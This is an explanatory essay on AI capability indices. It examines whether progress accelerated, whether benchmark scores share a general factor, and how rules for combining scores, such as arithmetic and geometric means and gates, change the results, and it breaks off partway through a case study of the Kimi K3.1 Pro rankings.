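METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that time horizons may have grown faster since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts that acceleration at 40%, starting in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

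Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully whether progress had accelerated, by fitting eight kinds of growth curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

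Lewis offers another explanation for the agreement between the Epoch index and METR's horizons. Many new benchmarks have appeared since the start of 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If the mix of tests shifted towards what the new models did best, their general capability would seem to rise faster than it did. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, so the benchmarks did change at about the time this explanation requires.

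METR's tasks could have a similar problem. The shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, come from a collection of brief software actions, and most of the rest come from a collection of longer jobs. Progress appears to speed up around the point where models have mastered the first collection and are working through the second. If both measures share this flaw, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

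Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. The formula is designed to allow for steeper benchmarks, and it may have done this correctly. Older benchmarks may also look less steep only because most of the models tested are recent and score close to the maximum on them. He chose the start of 2024 as a convenient dividing line and didn't test whether the acceleration disappears when the index uses only older or only newer benchmarks.

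The size of the acceleration also depends on the scale. If every unit below the level the best models had reached in April 2024 counted double, progress before that date would have been 0.704 units a year, almost the same as afterwards. The models' ranking would not change, but the acceleration would be gone. Nobody has a good reason to double those units, but the only reason not to is the assumed curve.

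The WeirdML result is the most useful clue because it comes from a single benchmark whose mix of tasks didn't shift towards reasoning. Epoch AI suggests that progress on it stayed steady because a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't focused on in training. If so, the acceleration was real but limited to the skills developers were training. Lewis attributes part of the acceleration to the choice of tests. Under either explanation, a near-doubling in the index would overstate how much faster AI was improving in general. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so its scores might not show an acceleration that did happen.

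## Whether AI abilities rise together enough to share one score

The formula behind the Epoch index gives each model a single capability score, which makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. They do on computer-based tests, where one number ranks AI models fairly well and a handful of a model's scores can predict about half of its other results to within four points. It is much less clear that a single ability causes this pattern, and one scale works badly when it covers both people and models.

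### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that all the tests drew on one quantity, general intelligence, or *g*. More broadly, a *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

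Later research has confirmed the pattern in many populations, as Krakauer explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and it predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. It also hardly depends on the choice of tests, since general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another.

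Psychologists still disagree about what causes *g*. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that test scores could correlate without any general ability, because the tests draw on some of the same narrower abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, which gives them a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5, although none of the abilities is general. A general factor can therefore be a useful summary of test scores even if nothing in the brain, or in an AI system, corresponds to it.

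### How to find a general factor

A correlation runs from −1, when high scores on one test always go with low scores on another, to 1, when the two rise together perfectly. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the test-takers. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another, their rank correlation is 0.8.

*Principal component analysis* is a way to find patterns across many tests at once. Researchers usually rescale the scores first so that every test has the same spread, with a variance of 1. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one test-taker to another. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and each later component does the same with what is left.

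If all the weights in the first component are positive and similar in size, it works much like an average, and researchers interpret it as a general factor. Its share of the total variance shows how much one number can summarise. In the simplest case, with k tests and the same correlation r between every pair, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Correlation between tests | 4 tests | 10 tests | 40 tests |
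|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 73% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

With few benchmarks, a single factor explains a large share of the variance in scores even if the correlations are modest. If that share is 63% in a study of four benchmarks and 51% in a study of 40, the benchmarks could be equally correlated in both.

### The case for a single number

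Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does.

Some of the pairs had only five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so one such pair is weak evidence, but a median over many pairs is much more reliable.

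Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component explains about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar cases. This may exaggerate the agreement between tests, because it assumes that models with similar results on some tests will have similar results on others.

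A stricter check is to hide some scores and try to predict them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) does this for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, using public sources that supplied 23% of the possible scores. Given a model's results on five benchmarks, the method predicted half of its other known scores to within 3.93 points. The five cover science, a broad expert exam, programming contests, general knowledge and the first version of ARC-AGI. For 27 models newer than the data used to predict their scores, the median error was 4.83 points.

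An error of four or five points is small for AI testing, since changing the harness alone can change a score by more than five. But it is too large to separate the leading models, which were one point apart on the Intelligence Index in October. Running five benchmarks can save a lot of money for someone who wants to know roughly how a new model will do on 100, but anyone choosing between the two best models still has to test them on the work they need done.

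Zeng and Papailiopoulos got their best predictions with two factors, but the first was clearly dominant. In groups of models all tested on the same benchmarks, it accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance, and the two together accounted for more than 91%.

Unequal preparation may hide some of the agreement between benchmarks. If one developer trains heavily on mathematics problems and another doesn't, a mathematics test will favour the first developer's model regardless of which model is more capable overall. Zhang et al., in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this advantage by giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. According to Zhang (2026), without that training the average agreement between 24 benchmarks was a Kendall's tau of 0.52, so two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. With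 the extra training, the rankings agreed much more closely and a single factor accounted for almost all the variation in scores.

This is the best evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of which tasks developers choose to train models on. But it concerns what models could do after extra training. Customers use models as sold, and the performance they get also depends on how unevenly developers prepared those models for different tasks.

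### A second component that looks like Claude

Epoch AI's second component is much weaker than the first and barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

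Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar in a different collection of scores. Four of the five models at one end of their second factor were older Claude models, and GPT-5.4 was near the other end. But their factor puts competition mathematics on the same side as agentic web search, whereas Epoch AI's puts mathematics and agentic work on opposite sides. Both studies found that Claude models have had an unusual mix of strengths, but their results don't agree on a second ability that every model has to some degree.

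Claude models' relative strengths have also changed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported in May that the models still performed better at software than at their overall index level. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall index in mathematics, closer than earlier Claude models had been.

### Has the general factor weakened?

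Krakauer argues that AI's general factor rose and then fell. He divided models into four periods and calculated the first component's share of the variance in each, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. For the two middle periods, he could add a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
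| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 (7 for five benchmarks) | 92% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

In his account, developers at first all used larger models and more data, which improved every ability at once. They then began to specialise, and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 split ability into deep search for an answer and broad recall.

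The fall to 64% is very weak evidence because the last period has only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if every score were random. Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with so few models.

The fall from 92% to 77% rests on more data, but that period ended just as the first reasoning models appeared, so they can't have caused it. Seven models is also still a small sample, since a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. Krakauer also recalculated the share on four benchmarks, adding models one at a time in order of release. The share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and settled at 93.3%. A test found a statistically significant change around the peak, but he cautions that the test can't separate a change in structure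 from the general trend over time. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods. As scores approach a test's maximum, the differences between models shrink and chance accounts for more of them, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But most of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of the subtraction. The general factor is nearly a plain average of the five scores, so a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation after subtraction would be about −0.25 even without trade-offs.

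The first factor still dominates in the study by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, which used scores up to May 2026 and covers mostly recent models. But they pooled models of different ages, which tends to strengthen a general factor. Testing whether the general factor has weakened would require repeating Krakauer's comparison with a few dozen models released within the same few months.

### People do not fit on the same scale

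The evidence against a single scale is stronger when it includes people. On a single scale, a test-taker who is ahead on one benchmark should be ahead on all of them, but people and models lead on different benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored about 95%, while highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On simple visual puzzles, ordinary people get almost everything right and many models do badly.

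*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on Epoch AI's scale and noted that one scale worked only approximately. A follow-up in September 2026 gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. The statistical fit, which included nine human groups from average people to committees of experts, produced these four:

| Ability | Typical tests | Leading models compared with people |
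|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Long practical tasks | Remote Labor Index, software projects | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, because nobody has run the main tests on recent models |

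The four-ability fit predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale did, by about 1,000 units (standard error 33) on a logarithmic measure of predictive accuracy. However, the comparison included the human groups, so it doesn't show how much four abilities would improve predictions for AI models alone.

The evidence for these four abilities is weaker than the evidence against a single scale. Only 6% of the possible results were available, an average of about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities, so the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently enough to put the best models below average people on abstract puzzles.

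A smaller experiment suggests why people and models differ. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) first confirmed that 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks share a general factor. They then gave ten models and 11 people a test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty.

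People scored 0.88 out of 1 from memory on the hard version with pictures, and nearly 1 when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had the full record of moves, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version. When Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99. Unlike people, who mainly had trouble remembering, the models had trouble using information they already had. A general factor among models may therefore differ from the one Spearman found in people, even if the statistics look alike.

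### Correlation without a shared ability

Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which alone can produce a general factor. Here are invented scores for six models on two skills.

| Model | Year | Chess | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2024 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

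In every year, the model that is better at chess is worse at translation. Across all six models, though, the two skills have a correlation of 0.92, and the first principal component explains 96% of the variance. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have the same problem of pooling models from different years. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

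Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component then explained 77% of the variance in scores, down from 90%, and every correlation between benchmarks stayed positive. Shared progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but not most of it.

Size could explain much of the rest. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, and larger ones are usually better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor among open models largely reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Similarly, when pupils at well-funded schools do better in both French and physics, the correlation is real but reflects the school's budget rather than a single talent for both subjects. Unlike release date,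 size can directly cause several abilities to improve at once, so a single score may work well for as long as developers keep making models larger.

Models also learn from much the same internet text, which gives them similar strengths, and some are close copies of one another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of which were modified or merged versions of a few originals. Treating them as independent data points makes any pattern look more certain than it is.

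The structure that best fitted those models had one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong), its average error in predicting individual answers was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the general factor alone. The separate factors therefore improve predictions only slightly. But Hardy and colleagues found that the same changes can accompany gains on one benchmark and losses on another, so the separate factors still matter for developers.

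### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund progress on all of them.

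The difference matters most for tasks nobody has tested. In the deep world, a rise in the index suggests that a model will also do better at an unusual job no developer has thought about. In the contingent world, the model may be no better at that job than its predecessor. Progress in the contingent world would also depend more on money, since every gain would need its own training data.

AI systems have sometimes gained one ability alone and sometimes many together. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

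Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests that abilities don't transfer freely, but developers might buy such data even if it improved other abilities too.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports newer evidence on the other side. Models improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models were also nearly as good at building large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results show that skills can spread beyond the tasks in training, though the new tasks still resemble familiar kinds of puzzle-solving and programming.

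The train-before-test result also fits the deep explanation, because one factor remained after every model had received the same training. But larger models may learn more from that training, and then the factor would again mostly reflect model size.

To distinguish the explanations, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure models were not trained on it, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make exceptions seem more common than they are.

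A developer could test this more directly by training several copies of one model, each on a single field, and testing every copy on all the fields. If training on law also improved chemistry and music, that would support the deep explanation, while gains only in the trained field would support the contingent one. Keeping the model's size fixed would rule out the main alternative explanation, a change in size.

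### Different speeds and missing dimensions

Abilities can be highly correlated and still improve at very different speeds. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. A model that is better at one is usually better at the other, so a single score can rank models. But models may match people at one ability years before the other, and a single score can't show when they will reach that level in each.

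Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales its separate indices for mathematics and software so that each rises at the same overall pace as the general index. As a result, the indices can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

The data also come mostly from tests of breadth. The 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected include mathematics, coding, knowledge, vision and agent tasks, so they cover much of breadth and some of autonomy. Coverage of breadth is still incomplete, since Epoch AI's general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index.

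The benchmarks almost entirely omit two of the six dimensions, physical agency and economic impact. Some use tasks from paid work, but none records what happens to a company's output or profits. Reliability is mostly missing too, because a benchmark usually reports only average accuracy. Puzzle tests cover part of adaptation, but not lasting learning. When Epoch AI had models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, the models played reasonably well from the start but improved little or not at all with practice.

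Apple's robot experiments don't settle whether the general factor extends to physical tasks. They compared successive Claude models, so they can't distinguish a shared ability from Anthropic's progress on everything at once. A proper test would need many models of similar age from several companies, all controlling the same robot.

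## Whether strength in one ability may offset weakness in another

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Anyone who gives it a single score has to decide how far the mathematics makes up for the missing memory. *Compensability* is the degree to which a combining rule lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. A plain average is fully compensatory and gives GPT-5 57%, but stricter rules can give it zero.

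### From the average to the weakest link

Suppose one assistant scores 90% for reasoning and 10% for memory, while another scores 50% for both.

| Rule | How it combines n scores | 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add them and divide by n | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply them and take the nth root | 30% | 50% |
| Harmonic mean | Divide n by the sum of 1/score | 18% | 50% |
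| Minimum | Take the lowest | 10% | 50% |

All four belong to one family, the *generalized means*:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much a high score can offset a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity.

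The geometric mean still allows compensation, and only the minimum rules it out entirely. Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained in one ability makes up for a point lost in any other, whereas under the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. The uneven assistant could therefore double its memory score from 10% to 20%, halve its reasoning score from 90% to 45%, and keep the same composite score.

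Working with proportions also requires a meaningful zero. The Epoch index has none, so a geometric mean that included it would change if Epoch AI added 100 to every model's value.

### What GPT-5's zero does

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, argues that a system that fails completely at memory or perception can't be called general, however high its average score. Fourati calculates the generalized mean of a system's ability scores for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. GPT-5 looks much further from AGI than it does on the arithmetic mean, but progress between the two models looks faster, because this score more than tripled while the arithmetic mean only doubled.

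Fourati used the first version of *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 58% because it awarded one more point for working memory than the current version does. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for those scores. It should be zero because at least one of the scores is zero, but Fourati replaces any zero with 0.000001, on a scale where 1 is full marks, to keep the formula from failing.

Fourati describes this floor as too small to affect the scores, but for GPT-5 it determines the result. With the current domain scores and a floor of 1%, the geometric mean becomes

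(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.39

The next table repeats the calculation for each rule, and then for an imagined GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage. These are new calculations from the current scores, not Fourati's published figures.

| Rule | Floor of 0.0001% (Fourati's) | Floor of 1% | Storage raised to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% | 60% |
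| Geometric mean | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 1% | 30% |

Nobody using a memory that works 0.0001% of the time could tell it from one that works 1% of the time. Yet raising the floor from 0.0001% to 1% adds 24 points to the geometric mean, while a real improvement from 1% to 30% adds only 15. If someone enters the scores as percentages, such as 90 instead of 0.9, but keeps the floor at 0.000001, the geometric mean falls to about 10%.

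Averaging over many values of p reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A floor of 1% would raise Fourati's measure for GPT-5 from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also simulates the increase in storage to 30%, under the label "GPT-6?", and finds that the measure rises substantially. By the calculation above, it would reach about 54%, while the arithmetic mean would gain three points.

A strict rule is meant to give a large reward for fixing the worst weakness, which may be right if memory is what holds the system back. But it also makes the index depend mostly on its least certain score. GPT-5's zero means only that it reached none of the pass marks for storage.

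### Dividing the abilities differently

A strict mean also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. Hendrycks's team scores memory storage and memory retrieval as separate domains, but *From Checklists to Clusters* reports that one broad factor covers both in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. If GPT-5's scores of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval became a single domain at 20%, its geometric mean over the nine domains would be 54% without a floor. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%.

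Dividing further has the opposite effect. In an appendix, Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each domain. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% because the model scored zero on adaptation, which is worth one of that domain's ten points. Its score for auditory processing falls from 60% to about 1%. Almost every system and person has some narrow ability close to zero, so a measure that penalized weakness heavily at every level would rate nearly all of them as incapable.

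Fourati supports the strict measure by comparing it with scores on other tests. GPT-5's strict score of 24% is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58% to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4's strict score of 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. On an easier test, both models would have scored higher, and the arithmetic mean would have looked like the better match. A better check would be whether the strict measure predicts which systems succeed at real work.

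The choice of rule can also change which model comes out ahead. Fourati reproduces 17 benchmark results from Google's launch report for Gemini 3 Pro, including scores for two competitors from late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 has the higher arithmetic mean (58.2% against 56.5%), but Claude has the higher geometric mean (42.3% against 39.7%). The order changes mainly because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, on which Claude scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. That result matters a great deal to someone who wants a model to operate a computer, but not to someone who wants help with mathematics.

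### Weighting abilities by how central they are

Another response to GPT-5's missing memory is to give important abilities more weight. Brett Reynolds argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights treat a slow system and one that can't retain anything as equally impaired, although the slow one can still learn over time.

Reynolds proposes weights based on *centrality*, which combines two sources. One is how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. The other is a judgement about which abilities depend on which:

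weight = λ × (correlation with general intelligence) + (1 − λ) × (judged dependence)

Both quantities are rescaled to add up to 1 across the ten domains. Reynolds varies λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data always count for more, and wants testers to publish the resulting range next to the equal-weight score.

| Domain | Reynolds's example weight | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 70% |
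| General knowledge | 13% | 90% |
| Mathematics | 13% | 100% |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 100% |
| Working memory | 12% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 8% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 60% |
| Memory storage | 7% | 0% |
| Memory retrieval | 7% | 40% |
| Speed | 6% | 30% |

With these weights GPT-5 scores about 64%, seven points more than with equal weights. The proposal started from the objection that equal weights penalize missing memory too little, but its example weights reduce storage from 10% to 7% of the total and give more credit for what GPT-5 already does well. Reynolds calls them illustrative and open to revision. Still, the result shows that choosing weights is separate from deciding whether strong scores may offset weak ones. A weighted average allows this just as an unweighted one does, but at different rates, and with these weights one point of reasoning makes up for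 two points of storage.

The correlations found in humans may not hold for machines, so Reynolds suggests eventually adding evidence from experiments on AI systems. Researchers would weaken one ability, for instance by limiting how much a system can store, and measure how much the others decline. An ability would get a large weight if weakening it damaged all the others.

### Scoring whether abilities last

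Reynolds also proposes three measures of whether abilities persist, each scored from 0 to 1. Profile stability measures whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses after a delay, without its usual tools or with reworded questions. Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system retains in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later. Error decay measures how much errors decrease over about five attempts with minimal feedback, with a penalty for attempts that make things worse.

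The combined stability score is the geometric mean of the scores for profile stability, error decay and durable learning. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on these gets about 0.55, while an arithmetic mean would give it 0.67. Reynolds chose the geometric mean because the three can only partly substitute for one another.

Profile stability must be interpreted carefully, as Reynolds points out, because it compares only the pattern of scores. A system whose every score fell by half would still get a perfect 1, so testers also have to report the change in the average score. Durable learning is the most useful of the three measures for the question of compensation, because it directly tests for a weakness that a long context window could hide.

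### Gates that every ability must pass

A gate is a minimum score that a system must reach however well it scores elsewhere. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses gates to define levels of AI, from fixed office automation at level 0 to "full AGI" at level 4, with superintelligence above that. The scale is modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use.

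To reach level 4, a system needs at least these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Ability | Minimum for level 4 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy, generality, planning | 0.90 each |
| Memory, accuracy of its picture of the world | 0.85 each |
| Use of tools, economic output for its cost | 0.80 each |
| Coordination with other agents | 0.70 |
| Improving itself | 0.60 |
| Physical action | Optional |

The system also has to keep working without human repairs while websites and software change, and to find and adopt a new kind of tool on its own. Testers then take the tool away, and the improvement counts only if it disappears with the tool. A system's level is the highest one at which it passes everything, so perfect scores elsewhere would not make up for 0.84 in memory.

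Gates have a practical advantage over every kind of mean because they compare each score only with its own threshold, so points of planning and points of memory don't have to be worth comparable amounts. But someone still has to choose the thresholds and decide which abilities get one. Chojecki, for example, makes physical action optional, so a system without a body can count as full AGI, though other definitions would reject it.

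Gates also magnify measurement error. Suppose a system meets all nine required minimums, but noise gives it only a 90% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it passes all nine just 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Retakes would help such a system, but would also let weaker ones through by luck.

A gate gives no credit for progress short of its threshold, so Chojecki publishes an index alongside the levels, a weighted geometric mean of the ten scores. An optional penalty for unevenness multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median. For the imagined GPT-5 with 30% for storage, this would lower the index from 54% to 42%. The geometric mean already lowers the index for the same weakness, so the penalty counts it twice.

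The paper's example doesn't follow its own formula, under which a zero on any ability makes the index zero. In a table of invented results, a language-model agent that scores zero for improving itself gets an index of 0.40, the plain average of its nine scores. This affects no real system, but anyone adopting the index would first need to find out which rule it uses.

### The Human Development Index changes its mean

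Development economists have argued over the same choice for longer. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income. It rescales each to a score between 0 and 1, here called L, S and Y. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formulas before and after the index changed in 2010:

old HDI = (L + S + Y) / 3

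new HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

*Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010), a background paper for the UN, proposed that the Human Development Index switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean of its health, education and income scores. Under the arithmetic mean, the three were perfect substitutes, so enough extra income could make up for any loss of life expectancy. The geometric mean was meant to reward balance among them.

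Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the new formula had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries. If a poor country's health system collapsed and people died younger, its HDI could still rise. Suppose, for example, that a country's life expectancy score falls from 0.50 to 0.45, its income score rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and its schooling score stays the same. The old HDI falls by 0.01, because the loss of 0.05 is larger than the gain of 0.02. The new HDI rises by about 2.6%, because a 20% gain in income outweighs a 10% loss in life expectancy.

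After the UN adopted the geometric mean in 2010, the Human Development Index implicitly valued an extra year of life over 17,000 times more highly in the richest country than in the poorest, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. When a country's income is near the bottom of the scale, a small increase in income raises the index as much as an extra year of life does, so the index puts a very low monetary value on that year. The UN changed the bounds of the scales at the same time, but the geometric mean caused the fall in longevity's value. Different bounds would have softened the effect, much as a different floor changes GPT-5's score.

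The new approach also has a reasonable defence. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, argues that health, education and income complement one another to some degree, and that recognising this doesn't undermine the priority of lives in poor countries. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's preferred alternative makes more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings.

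A geometric AGI index would allow the same kind of trade-off. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 1% to 2%, its reasoning score could fall from 70% to 35% without changing the total. Fourati's measure would encourage a similar trade, because it also rewards proportional gains in the weakest domain. People who propose a strict mean usually want to stop strong abilities from hiding weak ones, but when a weak ability scores near zero, a tiny gain in it can hide a large loss in a strong one.

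### Matching the rule to the use

The arithmetic mean is appropriate when the abilities serve separate jobs. If a company uses AI for translation and bookkeeping, good translations are useful even if people still do the accounts. The weights in the mean should reflect how much of each job there is.

The harmonic mean is suited to averaging the speed of work done in stages. If half the pages in a job are done at 90 an hour and the other half at 10, the whole job averages 18 pages an hour, because the slow half takes most of the time.

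A geometric mean is best justified when every job needs all the abilities and each can fail independently. The chance of success is then the product of the separate chances, and the geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as that product. But the scores must be success rates on the parts of the job, and a zero must mean that the job can't succeed. GPT-5's storage score of zero doesn't meet the second condition, because a long context window could substitute for the missing memory on some jobs.

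Setting a passing score for each ability (a gate) or reporting only the lowest score (the minimum) suits a claim that a system has every ability on a list. If AGI is defined as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, a system that lacks one isn't AGI, even if it averages 95%. Gates also suit safety, where no amount of skill should make up for a serious risk. Both methods track progress poorly, because the minimum wouldn't change if the scores for nine abilities doubled and the lowest stayed the same.

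Researchers could choose between the means partly by experiment. They would score a few dozen systems on every domain, have each do the same set of real jobs, and find the value of p that best predicts success on jobs left out of the calculation. A value near 1 would show that strengths make up for weaknesses in that work, and a strongly negative one would show that the weakest ability determines success. Nobody can yet run this test on the framework that started the argument, because ten-domain scores have been published only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

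## How composite indices have misled

However an index combines its scores, people tend to remember the total and forget the method. In the cases below, the arithmetic was mostly sound, and the mistakes came from drawing conclusions that the total couldn't support.

### Kimi's four days near the top

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, by 4 November. Anyone can download and run a model whose weights are published (an "open-weight" model), so many people want to know how far the best one trails the leading closed models.

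Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so highly against the leaders before. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had dethroned GPT-6 Astra. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 with version 5.

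| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
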